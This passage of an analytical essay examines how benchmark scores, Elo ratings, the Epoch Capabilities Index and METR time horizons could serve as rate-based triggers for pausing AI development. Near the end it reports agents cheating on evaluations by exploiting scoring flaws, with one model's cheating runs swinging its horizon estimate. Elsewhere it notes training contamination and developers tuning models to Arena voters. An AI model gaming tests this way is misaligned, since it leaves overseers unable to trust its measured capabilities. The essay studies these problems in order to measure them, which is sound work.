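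The largest difference came from the harness, the program that relays the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. All the Astra scores above used ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. ARC Prize also ran Astra on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, and there it scored 99.9 per cent. Using that score in the last row makes progress in the second interval seven times as fast in points and five times as fast in log-odds, enough to meet even OpenAI's fivefold multiple.

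People do compare scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness can change scores without a new model. A trigger based on a benchmark has to fix the harness, prompt and effort setting along with the problems.

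ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how efficiently a model plays, not just on how many games it solves, so their log-odds are not the logarithm of any real odds. For each level that a model finishes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Suppose a model finishes every level and cuts its actions from four times the human number to twice that number, and then to the same number. Its score rises from 6 to 25 to 100 per cent, so the second gain is four times the first. Without squaring, its score would rise from 25 to 50 to 100 per cent, and the second gain would be twice the first.

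### FrontierMath Tier 4

On FrontierMath Tier 4, progress sped up on both scales. Epoch AI commissioned these research-level problems mostly from mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, who turned a few weeks of their own work into a question with a computer-checkable answer. The best score was about 5 per cent at the launch on 11 July 2025, according to henry's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 19 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent by OpenAI's count.

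The score rose 2.5 times as fast from November to September as from July to November when measured in points, and 1.5 times as fast in log-odds. A trigger set at a twofold speed-up would again have fired only on the points scale. But Gemini's score has a standard error of 6 points. If the score were one standard error higher or lower, the speed-up in log-odds could be between 1.2 and 2.4 times, so we can't tell from these data whether the pace doubled.

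Epoch AI also corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, between the last two scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Correct solutions are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. In the extreme case, no model could have earned credit on any of the 19 faulty problems, and the highest possible score on the old set was 62 per cent. The scores of 5 and 19 per cent then become about 8 and 31 per cent of the solvable problems, and the speed-up shrinks to about 1.3 times on both scales.

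Another change worked in the opposite direction. In November 2025, shortly before Gemini 3 Pro came out, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because they were increasingly reaching the old limit. The higher limit probably enlarged the gain in the first interval and hid some of the later acceleration.

### The last problem

Log-odds has no ceiling, but near 100 per cent it depends on very few problems. Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally leaves those out, so Astra's 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 out of 41, or log-odds of 3.69. Solving one problem fewer would give 2.97, and solving one more would give infinity. In the middle of the range, going from 20 solved problems to 21 adds only 0.10.

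Statisticians often avoid the infinity by adding half a problem to both the solved and the unsolved count. Solving all 41 then gives 4.42 and solving 40 gives 3.30, so the last problem adds 1.1 units. If they added a tenth of a problem instead, the last problem would add 2.4 units, so a trigger that relied on this step would depend on an arbitrary constant.

The measured rate would also depend on luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of the same model, GPT-5 Pro, that each solved six problems but not the same six. Together they solved eight. One problem matters little at that level, but at 40 out of 41 it can determine whether the rate is finite.

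Counting every problem that any model has ever solved would make this worse, because that count can only rise. henry reports that it had reached 100 per cent by September 2026. Astra had solved the one problem that no earlier model had, but apparently missed another that earlier models had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

A benchmark can also show a sudden jump because of how it scores each answer. This issue came up in an older debate about larger language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did well. They called these abilities emergent and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

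Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how answers were marked. They gave arithmetic problems to models of the GPT-3 family. Performance jumped as the models grew when only a completely correct answer counted, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they measured how many symbols were wrong. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, appeared under just two ways of marking, one requiring an exact match and the other the correct choice from a list.

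If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability q, and the steps are independent, it gets all ten right, and so scores an exact match, with probability q¹⁰. In this example, the log-odds of getting a single step right rise by one unit at a time.

| Log-odds of one step | Chance of one step | Chance of all ten | Log-odds of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | −6.93 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.4% | −3.09 |
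| 2 | 88.1% | 28.1% | −0.94 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 61.5% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 83.4% | 1.61 |

The score for whole answers rises by 4 points, then 24, then 33, which looks like a breakthrough. Converting that score to log-odds overcorrects. The log-odds gains fall from 3.8 units to 1.1, so steady improvement in each step looks like a marked slowdown. A trigger that used log-odds for long, all-or-nothing tasks could therefore miss a real acceleration.

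Wei replied in 2023 that for many tasks people want the exact answer. A wrong sum is of little use even if most of its digits are right. That is a good reason for users to care about the jump and for a level-based trigger to use exact-answer scores. But a rate-based trigger has to compare gains at different levels, and Schaeffer et al.'s objection still applies to that comparison.

Later work suggests that the marking does not explain every jump, so finer marking does not guarantee a smooth curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models of different sizes performed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and then improved, even with continuous marking. ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example. Its designers gave partial credit for slow solutions and expected models to need many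 more actions than people. ARC Prize found that the results were closer to all or nothing, with frontier models usually playing about as efficiently as humans once they had worked out a game's rules.

### Faulty problems

Faulty problems create a second ceiling below 100 per cent, and its level is unknown until someone checks the problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a solution counts if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 tasks make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no correct solution to them could pass, a model could score at most 83.6 per cent without cheating.

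Ordinary log-odds understates progress towards such a ceiling. With a true ceiling c, and a floor g that a model can reach by guessing, the corrected formula is

L = ln((p − g) / (c − p)).

On SWE-bench Verified the floor is close to zero. A rise from 70 to 80 per cent equals 0.54 units with a ceiling of 100 per cent, but 1.46 units with a ceiling of 83.6 per cent. Accounting for the fault rate alone therefore multiplies the measured progress by 2.7, which is more than the multiple in Anthropic's threshold.

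Some models can score above the true ceiling because of what they saw in training. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, and a model that remembers the official solution may pass a test that rejects other correct ones. Training on similar problems can have the same effect. While testing Google's Gemini 3, ARC Prize saw the model use the colour code of an earlier ARC benchmark, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation suspects that developers' models have trained on many similar puzzles. A trigger could then fire because developers had prepared for the test.

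Checks for faulty problems tend to come late, because the faults matter most when models have solved nearly all the other problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026, a year and a half after the first problems came out, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. An auditor who recalculates old scores after such a correction may find that a trigger should have fired months earlier or not at all.

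### Replacing a saturated benchmark

Once a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, and the scores start again near zero. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, which contains 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3 per cent, in the same month that it scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4.

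The new benchmark may also test something different. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles, while the third requires exploration, memory and planning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5, 90.4 and 30.2 per cent on the three, respectively. To join these scores into a single series, someone must decide how many points on one benchmark equal a point on another.

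Running the same models on both benchmarks helps only if their scores lie in the middle of both ranges. Astra's two mathematics scores are at opposite ends, where a single problem changes the log-odds a lot. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. Combining many benchmarks into one index spreads this risk, but replacing one benchmark with another leaves a gap in the record.

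A single benchmark now rarely lasts long enough for a rate-based trigger. Scores on Tier 4 went from about 5 per cent to saturation in 14 months. Davidson's proposed pause rule compares 18 months of progress with an earlier baseline, so Tier 4 would have saturated before the first comparison was complete.

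## Elo ratings and composite capability indices

Unlike a benchmark score, an Elo rating has no ceiling, because it compares a model with other models, which also improve. A composite index avoids the ceiling by linking each benchmark to a harder one before models saturate it. Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) use nearly the same equation, and both can rise faster for reasons unrelated to improvements in AI.

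### From wins to ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised his system to rate chess players. Its modern form rests on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a positive strength s, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = s_A / s_B.

The rating R is the logarithm of strength, with 400 points for every factor of ten:

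R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + constant.

Subtracting one player's rating from the other's removes the constant and leaves 400 times the logarithm of the odds. The chance that A wins is therefore

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

Suppose Anna beats Ben in three games out of four. Her odds are 3 to 1, and 400 × log₁₀(3) is about 191, so her Elo rating is 191 points higher than his. If Clara beats Anna equally often, Clara's rating is 382 points higher than Ben's. Adding rating differences is equivalent to multiplying odds, so Clara's odds against Ben should be 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance of winning, even if they have never played each other.

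Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes none of these predictions, so the zero is arbitrary. The figure of 400 is also a convention.

### Linear in points, exponential in odds

Suppose the best chess program gains 50 points every year. The table shows its results over time against a program that was its equal in year 0.

| Year | Points gained | Odds against the old program | Chance of winning |
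|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress can be linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds of winning and slowing in the probability of winning. Ord complains that researchers overlook this when they contrast chess, where AI improves "only" linearly, with other fields where it improves exponentially.

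A chess result can be predicted from either the difference between two players' ratings or the ratio of their strengths, so chess gives no reason to prefer one measure over the other. As with hours and doublings of task length, the choice determines whether a trigger fires. On this steady trend, a rule set at twice the baseline rate would eventually fire if it used strengths, but never if it used ratings.

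### What an Elo slope depends on besides ability

The best-known ranking of this kind for AI is Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The Arena began with Elo's original method, which updates the ratings after each game. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, warns that the result can depend on the order of the comparisons. Both platforms instead fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that this gives old and new votes the same weight and assumes that the models never change. New votes can also change old ratings, so an auditor may find a different slope next year for the same past period.

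Distortions threaten a rate-based trigger mainly when they change between the baseline period and the present. A constant distortion, such as an equal bonus for every model, does little harm because it cancels out when the auditor compares two slopes.

A model's rating can depend on which opponents it meets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of opponents should make no difference, apart from chance. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for close relatives. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7 per cent of the votes that were not ties, which corresponds to a gap of 105 points. Their results against a shared set of other models implied only 60.3 per cent, or 73 points. Similar models differ in few respects, so the better one wins more consistently, whereas the choice between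 two different kinds of answer is more a matter of taste.

Votes between versions of the same model were as lopsided as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a rating gap 37 per cent larger. The excess was 19 per cent when Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, as the Arena does. A smaller set of newer votes showed an effect in the same direction, though the margin of error for versions of the same model just included no effect. Even with the 19 per cent figure, an auditor could mistake a 1.7-fold speed-up for a twofold one by measuring the baseline against rival companies' models and the current pace against the developer's own previous version.

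The mix of questions has also changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that non-English questions grew from 23.9 per cent of the Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. The share of mathematics and coding questions grew too. Such a shift can change the ratings even if no model changes. If one model beats another in 70 per cent of votes on coding and 50 per cent of votes on everything else, and coding grows from a fifth of the votes to three fifths, its overall share of wins rises from 54 to 62 per cent, and the rating gap between the two grows from 28 points to 85.

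Retired models add to the problem, because their votes all come from the older mix of questions. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models to visitors without announcing it. They also simulated votes on four models as the questions shifted from one kind of task to another. One model had a 90 per cent chance of beating a second model on the first kind of task, equivalent to a 382-point lead, but a 20 per cent chance on the other, equivalent to a 241-point deficit. Retiring the second model halfway through changed the final ranking.

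Retiring old models also leaves fewer direct comparisons between them and today's models. Ratings for the two groups can be compared only if a chain of votes links them, with some wins in each direction. If the newer models won every vote against the older ones, no finite rating gap would fit the results, and a slope spanning both groups would be infinite.

*SciArena* cites studies which suggest that the length and formatting of an answer, and not only the model's ability, may influence voters. Developers can also train for the voters' questions and tastes. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in their share of Arena training data. Another AI then judged each version against a Llama model on hard Arena questions. The version without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the version with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent, a gain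 equivalent to about 200 Elo points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. A developer that adopted this kind of training between two releases would seem to be making faster progress.

A model's rating also depends on which versions its developer enters. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4, and the Arena let some developers publish only their best result. To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would start about 20 points too high on average, until further votes corrected its rating. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, but anyone can repeat this kind of experiment.

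An auditor could hold the questions, the judges and a group of reference models fixed, but the ratings would still hit a ceiling. Once nearly every answer to the fixed questions is good, the judges choose by style, and a much more capable model wins only slightly more often. Chess Elo ratings have less of this problem because the rules determine the winner.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

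The ECI needs no voters, because its opponents are benchmarks. Ho and colleagues extend the S-curve for a single benchmark to many at once. Every model m has one ability C for all of them, and every benchmark b has its own difficulty D and steepness α. In log-odds the curve reads

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_b × (C_m − D_b),

where p is the model's score on the benchmark. If all benchmarks had the same steepness, this would be the Elo formula in different units, with the benchmark as the opponent and its difficulty as the opponent's rating.

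Two benchmarks are connected if some models have been tested on both. In the following example, nobody tested the oldest model on the hard benchmark or the newest model on the easy one.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 27% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| Newest | – | 73% |

Assume first that both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, and set the easy one's difficulty at 0. The oldest model's log-odds on the easy benchmark are −1, so its ability is −1. The middle model's are 2, so its ability is 2. The middle model's log-odds on the hard benchmark are −2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. The newest model's log-odds there are 1, so its ability is 5. The oldest and newest models are therefore 6 units apart on the same scale, even though they took no test in common.

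If the models came out a year apart, progress was steady at 3 units a year. But if the hard benchmark has a steepness of 2, each unit of log-odds on it represents only half a unit of ability. The benchmark's difficulty then becomes 3, the newest model's ability falls to 3.5, and progress in the second year is half what it was in the first.

Finding the steepness requires a second model that has taken both benchmarks. Suppose this model scores 73 per cent on the easy one, which gives it an ability of 1. If it scores 5 per cent on the hard benchmark, the steepness is 1, and if it scores 2 per cent, the steepness is 2. In this example, whether progress appears to hold steady or halve depends on a few problems in a test that the shared models mostly fail.

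More models and benchmarks provide more such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The fit did not use the models' release dates, so the upward trend in the index does not come from an assumption about time.

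### Zero and unit

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty also leaves them unchanged if every steepness is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The published index uses different conventions, and in the table Epoch AI published in September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150.

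From GPT-4 to GPT-5, ability rose by 66 per cent on Ho and colleagues' scale (from 1.60 to 2.65) but by 19 per cent on the published index (from about 126 to 150 points). Neither percentage measures how much AI improved, because each depends on where its scale places zero.

The published convention also fixes the measured rate of progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 20 points in 413 days, or 17.7 points a year. If new tests showed that the gap in ability between the two models was a quarter larger than Epoch AI had thought, it would still count as 20 points on the index, and every other gap would shrink by a fifth.

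### Is the index an interval scale?

The ratio of two slopes on the index stays the same when the index's zero point or unit changes, as a trigger requires. But the ratio is informative only if equal steps on the index represent equal amounts of progress, which still has to be shown.

*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), part of a dispute over how to score search engines, recalls a test from Stevens. If a scale still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed, it is not even an interval scale. Cubing the ECI would not change which model ranks best, but it would change the relative sizes of the gains between models, which matter to a trigger based on the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 abilities of 1.60, 1.81 and 2.09, so the second gain is 1.3 times the first. After cubing, it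 is 1.7 times the first.

The cubed scale would predict every benchmark score equally well if the formula took the cube root first, and the same is true of any other relabelling that keeps the order. The case for the original scale is its simplicity, since differences on it are enough to predict scores, with a curve that varies between benchmarks only in steepness. But using strengths and their ratios would be just as simple, so the equal intervals come from the choice of formula.

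The formula can still be tested and found wrong. In chess, the curve that links ratings to results also predicts results between players several steps apart. If each of four players beats the next 75 per cent of the time, adding the three rating gaps predicts that the first will beat the last in 96.4 per cent of games on the logistic curve used above, and in 97.8 per cent on a normal curve. Enough games can show which prediction is more accurate. *Simulating Ability* (2013) reports that Elo's original system used the normal curve, but that the United States Chess Federation switched to the logistic one after finding that it matched real results better.

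Benchmark scores have not settled whether the ECI's S-curve is the right shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. It accounted for 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 per cent for the S-curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. Under the straight line, going from 5 to 15 per cent on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as going from 45 to 55 per cent, but under the S-curve it takes three times as much. The index probably averages out much of this difference, because at most dates some benchmarks are in the middle of their range, where the curves are nearly the same, but it averages out less at the frontier when the few unsaturated benchmarks are still very hard.

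Several checks support the index. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. Frontier ability rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95 per cent of the results between 0.43 and 0.64, close to the 0.55 they found with all benchmarks included. Changing the benchmark that sets the zero and unit also made little difference. They found no clear signs that developers had inflated the index by preparing for particular tests. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on others, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but this difference could be due to chance.

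Comparing the ECI with a measure from outside its benchmarks gives better evidence of whether its steps are equal. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon. A straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85 per cent of the variation between models, with each unit of ability corresponding to a roughly 40-fold longer horizon. Equal steps in ability therefore corresponded to roughly equal numbers of doublings in the horizon, whatever the starting level. This supports treating the ECI as an interval scale if doublings of task length are already accepted as equal steps.

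The test with random benchmarks gives limited support for a trigger, because it shows that one average slope is fairly stable, while a trigger needs the ratio of two slopes. Dropping a benchmark might stretch the whole scale evenly, which would not change the ratio, or it might stretch only the years when models were improving on that benchmark, which would. The random selections also all came from the same pool of benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues think leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and the test cannot reveal a bias shared by the whole pool.

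### New benchmarks and old models

The choice of benchmarks matters partly because the index treats ability as a single number. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models were strong on GeoBench. Adding coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models' scores relative to those of Gemini models, and could change which models define the frontier and when it seems to have moved.

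The ECI uses one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the models have answered no new questions. Item response theory, the branch of test statistics the method draws on, avoids this by using the answer to each question. But its scale still depends on who takes the test, because, as *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) explains, ability estimates lie on the scale of the population whose answers were used to calibrate the questions.

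Updates to the ECI have changed the relative sizes of past steps between models. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 was 1.3 times as large as the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the same steps are 7.6 and 3.8 points, a ratio of 2.0. Shifting the scale's zero or changing its unit would have left the ratio the same. The models were also the same, and all three had been out for months before either fit. The difference between the ratios is well within the margin of error, but it could still set off a company's pause trigger if the threshold were a ratio of two.

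The uncertainty is largest for early models, which were scored on few of the tests used for later ones. GPT-4's 90 per cent interval in Epoch AI's table runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is set at exactly 130 by convention, so the gain between the two models, over 15 months, could be from about zero to 9 points. A baseline that relied on those two models would be nearly useless, because dividing later gains by a number that may be close to zero could give almost any multiple. Fitting a line through more models helps, but the other early models have many of the same problems.

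Ho and colleagues left out data from before 2023 for this reason. When they included it, the average pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower in the earlier years, or there may be too few scores to tell. A trigger set at twice the average pace would require 1.10 units a year without the earlier data and 0.84 with it. In the longer series, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also more than one and a half times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users were more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later change less noticeable, but they regard the estimates for early models as especially unreliable.

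The newest scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.2 Pro led the index in December 2025 with 155.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 with 162.5, a gain of 7.4 points in half a year. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90 per cent interval for the gain would run from about 4 to 11 points. Errors from a single fit are probably correlated, which may narrow the interval. The frontier score is also the highest of many uncertain scores, so luck tends to inflate it, as with the best of Meta's private variants.

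### What a trigger can say about an index

A trigger that uses the ECI or an Elo rating can detect a doubling of the slope, but not a doubling or percentage increase in capability, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the index rises by a steady 14 points a year, its annual percentage growth falls from 10.8 per cent at 130 points to 8.5 per cent at 165, solely because of the choice of zero.

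A gain of 120 Elo points doubles a model's odds of beating any fixed opponent. The progress needed to double its odds of success on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's steepness. An improvement that doubles the odds on a benchmark with a steepness of 1 multiplies them by eight on one with a steepness of 3, and neither factor measures how many times more capable the model became.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to provide a true zero. It places tasks on a difficulty scale that starts at zero, plots a system's success rate at each level and defines ability as the area under that curve. A system with an ability of 4 succeeds at about half the tasks of difficulty 4. On this definition abilities cannot be negative, and a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling. But calling it a doubling is justified only if someone can show that zero difficulty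 is a real zero and that the difficulty levels are evenly spaced.

A rule stated in points is safer than one stated in percentages, but it still depends on the unit. A limit of 28 points a year could become stricter or looser whenever Epoch AI refits the index, because the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay fixed while the other gaps move. A rule stated as a ratio of two slopes avoids this if the auditor calculates both from the same version of the index. The parties would also have to agree beforehand which version to use, since a ratio that is 1.3 in one version can be 2.0 in the next.

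## Agent task horizons

METR's time horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time, so it can meaningfully double, unlike an Elo rating or the ECI. An agent here is a model connected to software tools that it can use over many steps.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task, it averages the times of successful attempts using the geometric mean, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 per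 cent of the 228 tasks have no valid human timing, so METR uses a value supplied by an expert instead.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A stronger agent has a larger α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With an α of 4 and a β of 0.5, the horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours. The same agent has a 73 per cent chance of completing a 64-minute task and a 27 per cent chance of completing a 17-hour task.

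The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

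Horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so they can have a growth rate. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of frontier models' horizons over time, and the slope gives the doubling time. The scale has no maximum. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the upward trend is not built into the estimates. A trigger could fire if the doubling time halves.

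### The baseline decides whether the trigger fires

When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods on both the old and the new tasks. Dividing 365 days by each doubling time gives the number of doublings per year.

| Start of the period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doublings a year | Doubling time, new tasks | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
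| 2019 | 195.8 days | 1.9 | 196.5 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 2.2 | 130.8 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 3.4 | 88.6 days | 4.1 |

On the new tasks, the pace since 2024 was 2.2 times the pace since 2019 and 1.5 times the pace since 2023. A trigger set at twice the baseline pace would therefore have fired only with the longer baseline. On the old tasks, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.5, so the trigger would not have fired with either baseline.

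The shorter baseline includes a period when the horizon hardly changed. On the new tasks, METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version. A baseline that starts in 2024 leaves out this flat period, which probably explains part of the apparent speed-up. Choosing the start date after seeing the curve can exaggerate a change of pace, so a claim that the trend sped up in 2024 needs a statistical test, which Epoch AI has carried out.

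The three periods also overlap, which makes a speed-up look smaller than it was. Suppose the horizon doubles once a year for five years and then twice a year for two years. Progress has become twice as fast, but the average over all seven years is 1.29 doublings a year, and the recent pace is only 1.56 times that average. A trigger should therefore use a baseline period that ends before the period it tests.

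### New tasks and corrected estimates

METR's January update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and therefore produce a slightly different trend.

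METR described progress since 2023 as 20 per cent faster on the new tasks, but the doubling time fell by 21 per cent, which makes the slope 26 per cent steeper, because the slope is proportional to one divided by the doubling time. A rule has to specify whether it means a change in the doubling time or in the slope, since a 50 per cent increase in the slope cuts the doubling time by only a third.

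METR also changed the software that runs the agents. On the old tasks, the time horizon doubled 5.0 times from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 with the old software and 5.5 times with the new. This difference is well within the margin of error. On the new tasks, METR ran three models with both programs and found very little difference.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. METR says the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut removes 0.32 doublings, or about a month of progress at the pace since 2024. If the cut affects only the latest model, it lowers growth measured over two years by about 4 per cent and growth measured over six months by about 16 per cent. A trigger that measures growth over a short period is therefore more affected by such corrections.

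### Errors in the human times

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, although the estimate usually rests on a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, added the uncertainty in these estimates to the analysis. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

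The doubling time is more stable than the horizon itself. If every estimate of how long tasks take humans is wrong by the same factor, the horizon is wrong by that factor too, but its slope on a logarithmic scale, and therefore the doubling time, does not change. This favours a rate-based trigger over one set at a fixed level, such as a horizon of 40 hours.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose tasks that would take an average professional 1, 4 and 16 hours go to increasingly skilled people, who finish them in 1, 3 and 9 hours. If a model's horizon grows from the shortest task to the longest, it has doubled four times, but METR would record 3.2 doublings. If this understatement is the same at all task lengths, it lowers the baseline pace and the current pace by the same proportion, so their ratio does not change. If it affected only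 the longest tasks, which determine the newest models' horizons, it could hide a real acceleration.

### Running out of long tasks

The time-horizon scale has no maximum, but the length of the available tasks limits what it can measure. The January version of the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had timed only five of them, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

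Once a model solves most of the long tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond them to find the horizon. If a model succeeds at 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks and its curve has the same slope as GPT-5's (β of about 0.56), the curve reaches 50 per cent at 44 hours. If the model instead succeeds at 85 per cent, the horizon is 67 hours. With 31 long tasks, this difference in success rate is only one or two tasks, yet it raises the horizon by about half.

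The treatment of cheating can change the estimate even more. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the pace since 2024. An auditor could therefore report either a sharp slowdown or acceleration from the same runs. A trigger needs a rule for scoring runs that involve cheating, and the same rule has to apply to the baseline models.

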